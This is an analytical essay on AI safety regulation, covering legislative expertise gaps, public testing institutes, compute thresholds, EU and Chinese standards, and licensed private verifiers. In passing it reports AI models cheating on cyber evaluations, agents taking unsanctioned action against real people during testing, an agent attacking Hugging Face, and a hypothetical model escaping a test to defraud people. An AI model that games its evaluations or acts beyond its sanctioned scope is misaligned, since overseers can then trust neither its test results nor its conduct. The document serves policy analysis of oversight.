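# Private verifiers and AI safety rules: what legislatures do not know, and how delegated certification has worked in other industries

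## What legislatures do not know about frontier AI

In private verification, an outside body called a verifier, usually private, checks a regulated company or its product against a standard for a public purpose. Several American laws and bills of 2026 apply this idea to frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These texts use the term independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a verifier that a government licenses or designates. In 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

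Governments have delegated safety checks to private parties for more than a century, including checks on steam boilers, aircraft and medical devices. The case for doing the same with AI usually starts from a knowledge gap, in that developers know more about their systems than lawmakers and agencies do. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls the government's lack of knowledge a "technical deficit". The gap is real, but it is less clear whether it is a reason to rely on private verifiers or only a reason to build better public ones.

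### From a statute's aim to a test result

Legislatures seldom write tests themselves. A legislature passes a statute that states a general aim, and a public agency that gets its powers from the statute turns that aim into rules. Standards bodies, which are mostly private associations of engineers and companies, write technical documents on how to meet the rules. Someone then runs a test to decide whether a model passes.

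Under the European Union's AI Act, several steps separate the legal duty from an actual test. The Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the European Commission singled out four of these: help with a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but testing for a risk still takes an experiment, such as putting a model into a simulated company network to find out whether it can break in. Whoever runs the experiment has to decide how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use, whether its safeguards stay on, and what result counts as a failure, because the Act specifies none of these. Some laws do set a compute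 threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but it only determines which models face extra duties.

### Expertise, access, speed and translation

People who talk about the gap usually mean a lack of expertise. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. If a legislator asks an aide how worried to be, the answer depends on technical details of the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the institute had switched off a Windows protection called Credential Guard because it worked badly inside the simulation, and that an error in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. A security engineer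 could quickly judge how much those two facts matter, but an aide who also covers farm policy could not. Cybersecurity is also only one of the fields involved. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers, written by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues, call for experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety as well.

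Experts also need information, but developers hold the unreleased models, the training records and the results of internal tests, and they largely choose what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a House bill on federal AI testing, cited OpenAI's own disclosure when he raised the attack at a hearing the same week, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

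Good staff do not solve the separate problem of speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine companies that breach them only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). AISI cites results implying that a measure of what models can do on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that pace held through a two-year Congress, the measure would grow about fiftyfold. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

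Translation means working out what measurement would show that a risk is acceptable, and experts are not much better at this than anyone else. GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two OpenAI models, solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It is unclear whether that result shows an unacceptable risk. The institute ran the model with its safeguards off, against a network with no human defenders, and with the single narrow goal of recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

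The score also depends on how the test is set up. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing changes the capability it measures, and it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A legislature that wrote "no model may solve this test" into law would have to specify the computing budget, the defences and how to treat cheating, and it would still have no way to relate the score to the harm it wants to prevent.

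### What legislatures have to work with

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together cover every subject before Congress and answer constituents' letters. Committees have specialists, but few of them trained as engineers or scientists. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study technical questions for committees. The office had a board split evenly between the parties, brought in outside panels, and set out policy options without recommending one. It had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of a little over $20 million, or around $45 million in today's money. In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to reduce Congress's own spending, ended the office's funding. The statute that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it.

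The office's closure is good evidence that Congress lacks expertise, but weaker evidence about what else legislatures do not know about frontier AI. The office's studies often took more than a year, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

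State legislatures have passed most American AI law, but only about ten of the fifty are close to full-time. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years. In 2025, legislators in all fifty states introduced AI bills, more than a thousand in total. California's full-time legislature has gone further than most on verification, but Jefferson Public Radio describes its lawmakers as still learning what an AI evaluator does.

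Public institutes exist to provide expertise that legislators lack, and their resources differ greatly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some sources give $15 million because they include a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

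AISI reports that it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced a further £120 million for it in October 2026. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American center.

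The EU's AI Office has about 145 employees, but the unit that supervises the most advanced models has only 35 to 37, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* and other reports. More than 150 people will probably be necessary, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

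### The expert-agency alternative

Legislators do not understand drugs or nuclear reactors either. Few members of Congress could read a clinical trial, but hardly anyone thinks drug safety should therefore be left to the manufacturers. Congress required new drugs to be safe and effective, and gave the Food and Drug Administration the job of deciding whether each one is. A company may not sell a drug until the agency approves it, and must submit full reports of its trials to get that approval. Agency scientists then examine the data themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. AP makes the comparison with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national standards.

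A legislature's ignorance supports the case for private verifiers only if a public agency could not learn enough either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best test so far of whether a public agency can, and its most demanding work is a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network had three separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and security software on each machine. The models were given only an objective. GPT-6.2 Astra and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra both solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares these results with one from April, when an Anthropic model became the first to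 complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

The British institute has shown real skill: it built a test that separates one generation of models from the next, and it published the flaws in its own set-up. Developers seem to find its work useful. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the American center.

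However, the institute had help from a private security company, SpecterOps, in building the range, so even here the public body did not have all the expertise in-house. It spent five months on the work and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but GPT-6.2 Astra got in on its first try. The institute also had an accident during a routine cyber evaluation earlier in 2026, when AI agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It has since changed the security of its testing environment. A private verifier could make the same mistakes, but a legislature that sets up an expert agency should still expect it to sometimes misjudge how fast the technology moves.

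The more serious reservation is that AISI's access to models before release depends on arrangements with the companies. It could test the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which the public versions do not allow. But AISI has no direct regulatory powers. British law would allow a developer to stop answering its questions, whereas a drug company that refused to answer the Food and Drug Administration's questions could not sell its drug.

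### Pay, hiring and political will

The standard objection to a public agency is that it cannot hire the experts it needs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology director, told the House science committee that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, adds that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Rigid pay scales have also slowed recruitment in Brussels. The EU's frontier-model unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

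Pay looks like an obstacle that a government can overcome if it wants to. Britain chose to pay more. A job advertisement from September 2026, AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff. At the top level, £70,395 of the £145,000 is a "technical allowance" added to the base salary. Even the top salary is well below what a leading developer pays, but the pay has been enough to attract people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, presumably because they also value pre-release access to models and a direct line to the prime minister's office.

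A rival explanation is that governments lack political will rather than knowledge, and the American record of 2026 supports it fairly well. The US center is small, but it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was not total, since AISI lists a July assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it conducted jointly with the center. The center had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models days before the administration restricted their export, but its findings seem to have had little influence on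 the decision. In these cases the government seems to have had knowledgeable people but given them little say.

Political will is only part of the explanation. The EU passed a binding law with large fines, then struggled to staff the unit that enforces it. The US House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law with no votes against. The bill provides $20 million a year, the most a House budget rule allows, but Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

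Money could close most of the gap in expertise, and the sums are small beside what developers spend. It would also help with speed, since a well-funded institute can keep building new tests without a change in the statute, provided that the statute leaves the choice of test to somebody who can change it quickly. Access to developers' documents and models requires legal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act the Commission can demand documents from a developer, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or three percent of its worldwide annual revenue. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, and some of them asked about safety, security and independent evaluations of models. The EU therefore has the legal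 power but too few staff, while the UK has the staff but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The US has a small, capable team that lacks both the money and the legal power.

Even with a bigger budget and a right to obtain documents, a legislature would still not know what test score should count as a pass. Research can tie scores more closely to real harm, but how much risk the public should bear is a political choice. Setting a pass mark requires that choice, whether the verifier is private or public.

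## Three attempts to write technical detail into AI rules

Lawmakers who cannot specify a pass mark still need something measurable in a law, at least to determine which companies it covers. California, New York and the EU all use compute thresholds for this. The EU left most of the remaining detail to standards bodies. In China, a standards committee went further and set the percentages a chatbot must reach.

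### Counting operations

Most laws that define a frontier model do so by training compute, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The attraction is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from two numbers it has already chosen. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. The usual estimate is:

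training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count.

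Training a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly five times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. But it is about half of 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

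California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, took effect in January 2026 and also sets its threshold at 10²⁶. As National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above that threshold, and a "large" one if it also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The model in the example would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI but would not count as a frontier model in California.

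The formula suits pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It is less suited to reinforcement learning, when the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, because the computation depends on how many attempts it makes and how long they run. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its total, and the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, but someone still has to decide what to count. For example, a company can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and the small model then gains ability from computation outside its own training run.

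Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 4 × 10¹¹ for the model above. A million tokens of step-by-step reasoning would take 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the training computation. If a user pays for a hundred times more reasoning, the model may solve a problem it would otherwise fail, but the computation counted under the laws stays at 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

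Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that running models for users takes 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power. It also reports that Epoch AI, a research group, found that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for the model before it. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last.

### Frontier models below the line

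Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to very fast improvement in algorithms.

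The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, put many of the models far below 10²⁶. Kaplan thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier and never exceed 10²⁶ in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research.

This is a problem for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, covering the model's abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. That duty does not apply to a model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a rival that had never trained a model above the threshold would be outside the law altogether, however capable its models.

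The disclosure also shows how much the threshold depends on what the developer reports. Outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute of Claude models, and only Anthropic could correct them. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a lower threshold, so the disclosure supports its policy position. Still, it is hard to see why the company would understate the figure, since the disclosure shows that the law does not cover its own models.

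### How fast the line drifts

A fixed number would age well if the same amount of computing always bought the same ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how far this is from true. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related a model's capability C to its training operations F:

C = k log F + b

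Here k is the capability gained from extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimated value of k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, every year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations needs fewer than even the EU's threshold after about fifteen months, and 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years.

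The sixfold figure is shaky. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. They also assumed that the rate is the same for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, the same result would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Kaplan's disclosure makes the bottom of the range hard to believe, but it does not help much in choosing between threefold and sixfold.

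A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, more companies each year can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations, including those with outdated methods and unremarkable models. In time the law covers these inefficient developers while missing efficient ones that stay under the threshold.

Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden smaller companies, which are less able to absorb compliance costs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models are near 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. That figure cannot be right for most of the Claude models of 2026. His worry about small companies is more reasonable, but a revenue test like California's could address much of it. A bigger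 weakness is that, at sixfold progress, a tenfold cut offsets only those same fifteen months.

Another option is to measure something closer to ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This measure accounts better for improved algorithms, but it misses what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

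机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan uses to make this point. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability, 137 against 149. A rule that blocked models below a certain loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss.

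Comparing companies would also be difficult because the score changes with the training data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, which seems sensible for a laboratory but would be much harder to write into a statute than a single number.

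### Who may move the line

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the number if it goes out of date, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within a few months.

In Europe, the 10²⁵ line is a starting presumption that officials can correct in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer above the line may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

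California's provision for updating its definitions is much weaker. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to make them.

Legislators had considered letting officials adjust technical details by regulation. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors responded to opposition by removing the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, excluding models below the compute threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds by regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because a law aimed only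 at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security.

The California Legislature was aware of the problem when it passed SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for more legislation. The finding does not address the possibility that a frontier model from one of the largest developers could fall below the law's threshold.

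### Europe's late standards

Besides setting a compute threshold, the AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a bank decide on loans. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure.

The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption starts once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

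In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures that allowed some drafts to skip a final formal vote, to speed up the work. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

That was too late for the original timetable, under which most of the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new date for most stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

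The EU used the voluntary code of practice as a stopgap for general-purpose models until standards exist. The code was also late. The Act called for it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

Some of the delay is easy to understand. Standards committees work by consensus among national delegations, and this one had to turn the protection of fundamental rights into engineering requirements, which standards bodies had little experience of doing. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver. In 2025 it chose to postpone the duties instead, perhaps because it has so few technical staff.

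Hadfield and Clark's more basic objection is that this arrangement has a "democratic deficit". They argue that many of the choices in AI standards are about values, such as how much risk to public welfare to accept in exchange for efficiency, and that standards bodies outside government do not answer to voters for those choices. For example, a committee would be making a choice about values if it decided how far a hiring tool's error rates may differ between men and women, even if the decision appeared in a technical document.

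A standard can also leave such choices to the company. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, prescribes procedures but no level of performance. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor then checks that all this is in place. Two companies with similar hiring tools could both earn the certificate even if one tool wrongly rejected 2 percent of good applicants and the other 20 percent, as long as each company had followed its own process for deciding what was acceptable.

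A standard of this kind suits a hospital as well as a software company, and requirements such as keeping records and assigning responsibility do not go out of date when a new model appears. It also gives companies a reason to look for their mistakes, which they are unlikely to fix otherwise. But the certificate shows only that a company manages its risks in an organised way, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the product is safe. European officials did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient for the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a separate standard on quality management.

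### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for how a model must behave. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to respect "core socialist values", among other things, and require services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document that specifies how to do the assessment. A national standard with the same general design replaced it in November 2025.

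The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy and trade secrets. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. It must put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

In separate tests of refusals, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. It then samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of the permitted ones.

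The two refusal limits work well together. A model that refused everything would pass on the forbidden questions but fail on the permitted ones, so a company cannot comply by making its product useless. Companies also know in advance what limits they have to meet, while European developers have only the word "appropriate" to guide them.

The precision is partly an illusion, though, because the sample is small. With 300 questions, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 that it should have refused. A model whose true refusal rate is 93 percent, below the 95 percent limit, will still pass about one time in ten by luck. A model whose true rate is exactly 95 percent will pass only a little more than half the time. The document allows a company to run the assessment itself, so a company that fails could be tempted to draw another sample.

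The company also writes the questions, which is a larger problem. It can train the model on similar ones, and it has little reason to include the disguised requests that people use to get around a model's safeguards. A refusal rate measured on plainly worded questions is weak evidence of how the model responds to someone trying to trick it.

The percentage also gives every failure equal weight, so an insulting remark about a region counts as much as usable instructions for a weapon. A regulator might accept a 5 percent failure rate for the first but only a much lower one for the second. A service that just met the limit would answer 50,000 out of a million forbidden questions.

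The test also covers only what a model writes in reply to a question. It would not detect a model that can break into a company network when someone gives it the tools. The committee was aware of such dangers. The document also urges attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to make malware or biological weapons, but it sets no number for any of them.

### Which details a statute can hold

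The compute thresholds suggest that a statute can include a number as long as the number only decides who is covered and an official can change it without a new law. The EU meets both conditions, while California meets only the first. Kaplan's disclosure came less than a month before California's first review of the definitions was due.

Performance levels are harder to set in law. Even China's government kept its percentages out of the 2023 rules and left them to a technical committee, which can revise them more easily. The percentages also mean little unless the law settles who writes the questions and who runs the test. A statute can specify both, because they do not change with each new model. It can also specify which harms matter most, a choice Hadfield and Clark want to keep with elected governments.

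Europe's experience shows the risk of leaving technical detail to a standards body. The EU set a deadline for the standards, but the body missed it, and the EU had to delay the duties themselves because it had no substitute ready. A California government report of November 2026 recommends a different division of labour. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would require developers to meet safety standards, and licensed independent verification organisations would turn those standards into testing procedures and carry out continuing assessments.

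## The argument for licensed private regulators, and the objections

Under the proposal in California's report, the state would hand part of its job to organisations that know more about AI than it does. Political scientists call this delegation, and the standard worry is that the expert may want something different from the legislature. The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in the 1970s and 1980s. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran later used a version of it to explain how much discretion Congress gives agencies. Jonathan Bendor, Amihai Glazer and Thomas Hammond compared the main versions in a 2001 review.

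### Knowledge against bias

Suppose a legislature has to decide how strict the safeguards on a new AI model must be. The right level depends on how dangerous the model is, which the legislature cannot observe. If p is the strictness it chooses and ω is the strictness the model really needs, the error is:

x = p − ω

The legislature's loss is x², so it dislikes safeguards that are too weak or too strict, and doubling the error quadruples the loss. For simplicity, suppose ω has an average of zero and a variance of σ². A legislature that decides alone does best by choosing the average, p = 0, which gives it an expected loss of σ².

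Suppose the legislature instead delegates the choice to an agent who can observe ω but prefers safeguards that differ from it by b. The agent sets p = ω + b, so the error is always b and the loss is b². Delegation reduces the expected loss whenever the bias is smaller than σ. With σ = 3, the legislature expects a loss of 9 if it decides alone. Delegating to an agent with b = 2 lowers the loss to 4, but delegating to one with b = 4 raises it to 16.

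A public agency might be less biased than a private expert but also less well informed. If its bias is 1 and it can explain half of the variance in ω, its expected loss is the square of its bias plus the variance it cannot explain, or 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. This is lower than the legislature's 9 but higher than the private expert's 4. If the agency could explain three quarters of the variance, its loss would fall to 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, and it would be the best choice. The agency and the private expert have equal losses when the agency can explain two-thirds of the variance. Funding an institute like Britain's AISI raises the share an agency can explain.

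The model treats overly strict and overly weak safeguards as equally harmful, but a weak safeguard on an AI system that can help someone make a weapon could do far more damage than a strict one. The public's loss from a verifier that leans towards leniency may therefore exceed b². The model also takes the bias as fixed and known, when in practice it depends partly on who pays the verifier. Holmström's work suggests limiting the verifier's choices as a partial remedy. For example, a legislature could set a minimum level of safeguards and leave everything above it to the verifier.

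### What keeps a verifier honest

Most proposals for AI involve client-paid verification, in which the firm being checked chooses and pays its verifier. Suppose the verifier gains an amount g from lax work, perhaps because a strict report would cost it the client. There is a probability q that someone exposes the lax work, and the verifier then loses future business worth L. Honest work is the better bet if:

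q × L ≥ g

If a verifier would gain $2 million from a dishonest certification and lose $50 million of future business if exposed, the chance of exposure must be at least 4 percent to keep it honest. For a start-up with only $10 million of future business to lose, the chance must be at least 20 percent. This is a problem for AI, where many of the verifiers will be new.

The government can raise q, the chance that lax work is exposed, by re-inspecting work that a verifier has already passed. If its inspectors recognise lax work only half the time, they must re-inspect 8 percent of the verifier's cases for q to reach 4 percent. Many verifiers would do honest work without this threat, and others might become lenient without weighing the gain against the risk. But a law that relies on verifiers should make honest work more profitable than lax work.

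### Regulatory markets

The best-known scheme for licensing private regulators of AI dates from 2019, when Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* that governments create a market in regulation. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so he has worked for two of the companies that the scheme would regulate. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. The 2026 journal version presents the scheme as an answer to two failings of existing AI rules.

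One is the technical deficit, by which they mean that the rules are not detailed enough for developers to know how their systems must perform. They contrast this with Canada's toy safety rules. A soft toy fails if samples of its outer fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catch fire within a second of touching a flame and the fire then spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable rule defines when an AI system is "fair" or "robust".

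The other is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark see in leaving value judgements to standards bodies. They do not object to engineers standardising screw threads or steel rails, since the public has little at stake in the details. The public has more at stake in AI standards but cannot easily read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

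In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Every company in the industry must hire one licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes the technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. Its authority comes from both the government and its contract with the company. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes.

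Licensed private regulation differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goals, and from an ordinary outcome-based rule because the regulated company does not choose the method. Hadfield and Clark mainly want to attract investment into tools for regulating AI. For example, a private regulator might take data directly from a company's self-driving cars and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour before it causes a crash. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would build such tools even if they could hire the engineers, because public employers seldom reward people for taking financial risks.

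They also hope private regulators would work across borders. In one of their examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for equal treatment of different groups. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Governments would not have to agree on a common standard, which makes the idea more realistic than a treaty.

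The proposal's worked example for frontier AI concerns the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies, which attack models to find ways around their safeguards, and sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed company. An expert group decides who gets a licence, starting from the general principle that a licensee's work should give "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to make certain toxins more easily than before. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, re-evaluate licensees often at first, and add more specific requirements as they learn.

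### Private governance and Fathom's model

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary version of much of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. If a developer joined and passed, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of compensation for harm, over damage that a user caused by misusing its model. The protection would not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people.

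Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when a caller defrauds someone. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse could look foreseeable to a jury, and that a single bad ruling could set back American AI for months. In a shorter account, Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, he adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from publishing new and unlikely dangers they find, because they may later want to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

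The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the industries with this kind of liability protection are, as Ball notes, among the most heavily regulated in America. The shield is a fair exchange only if the private standards are demanding. That version of the plan also gave developers more protection, covering all tort liability in the state. The longer paper includes weaker options, such as a shield that stops at $500 million of property damage, or a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

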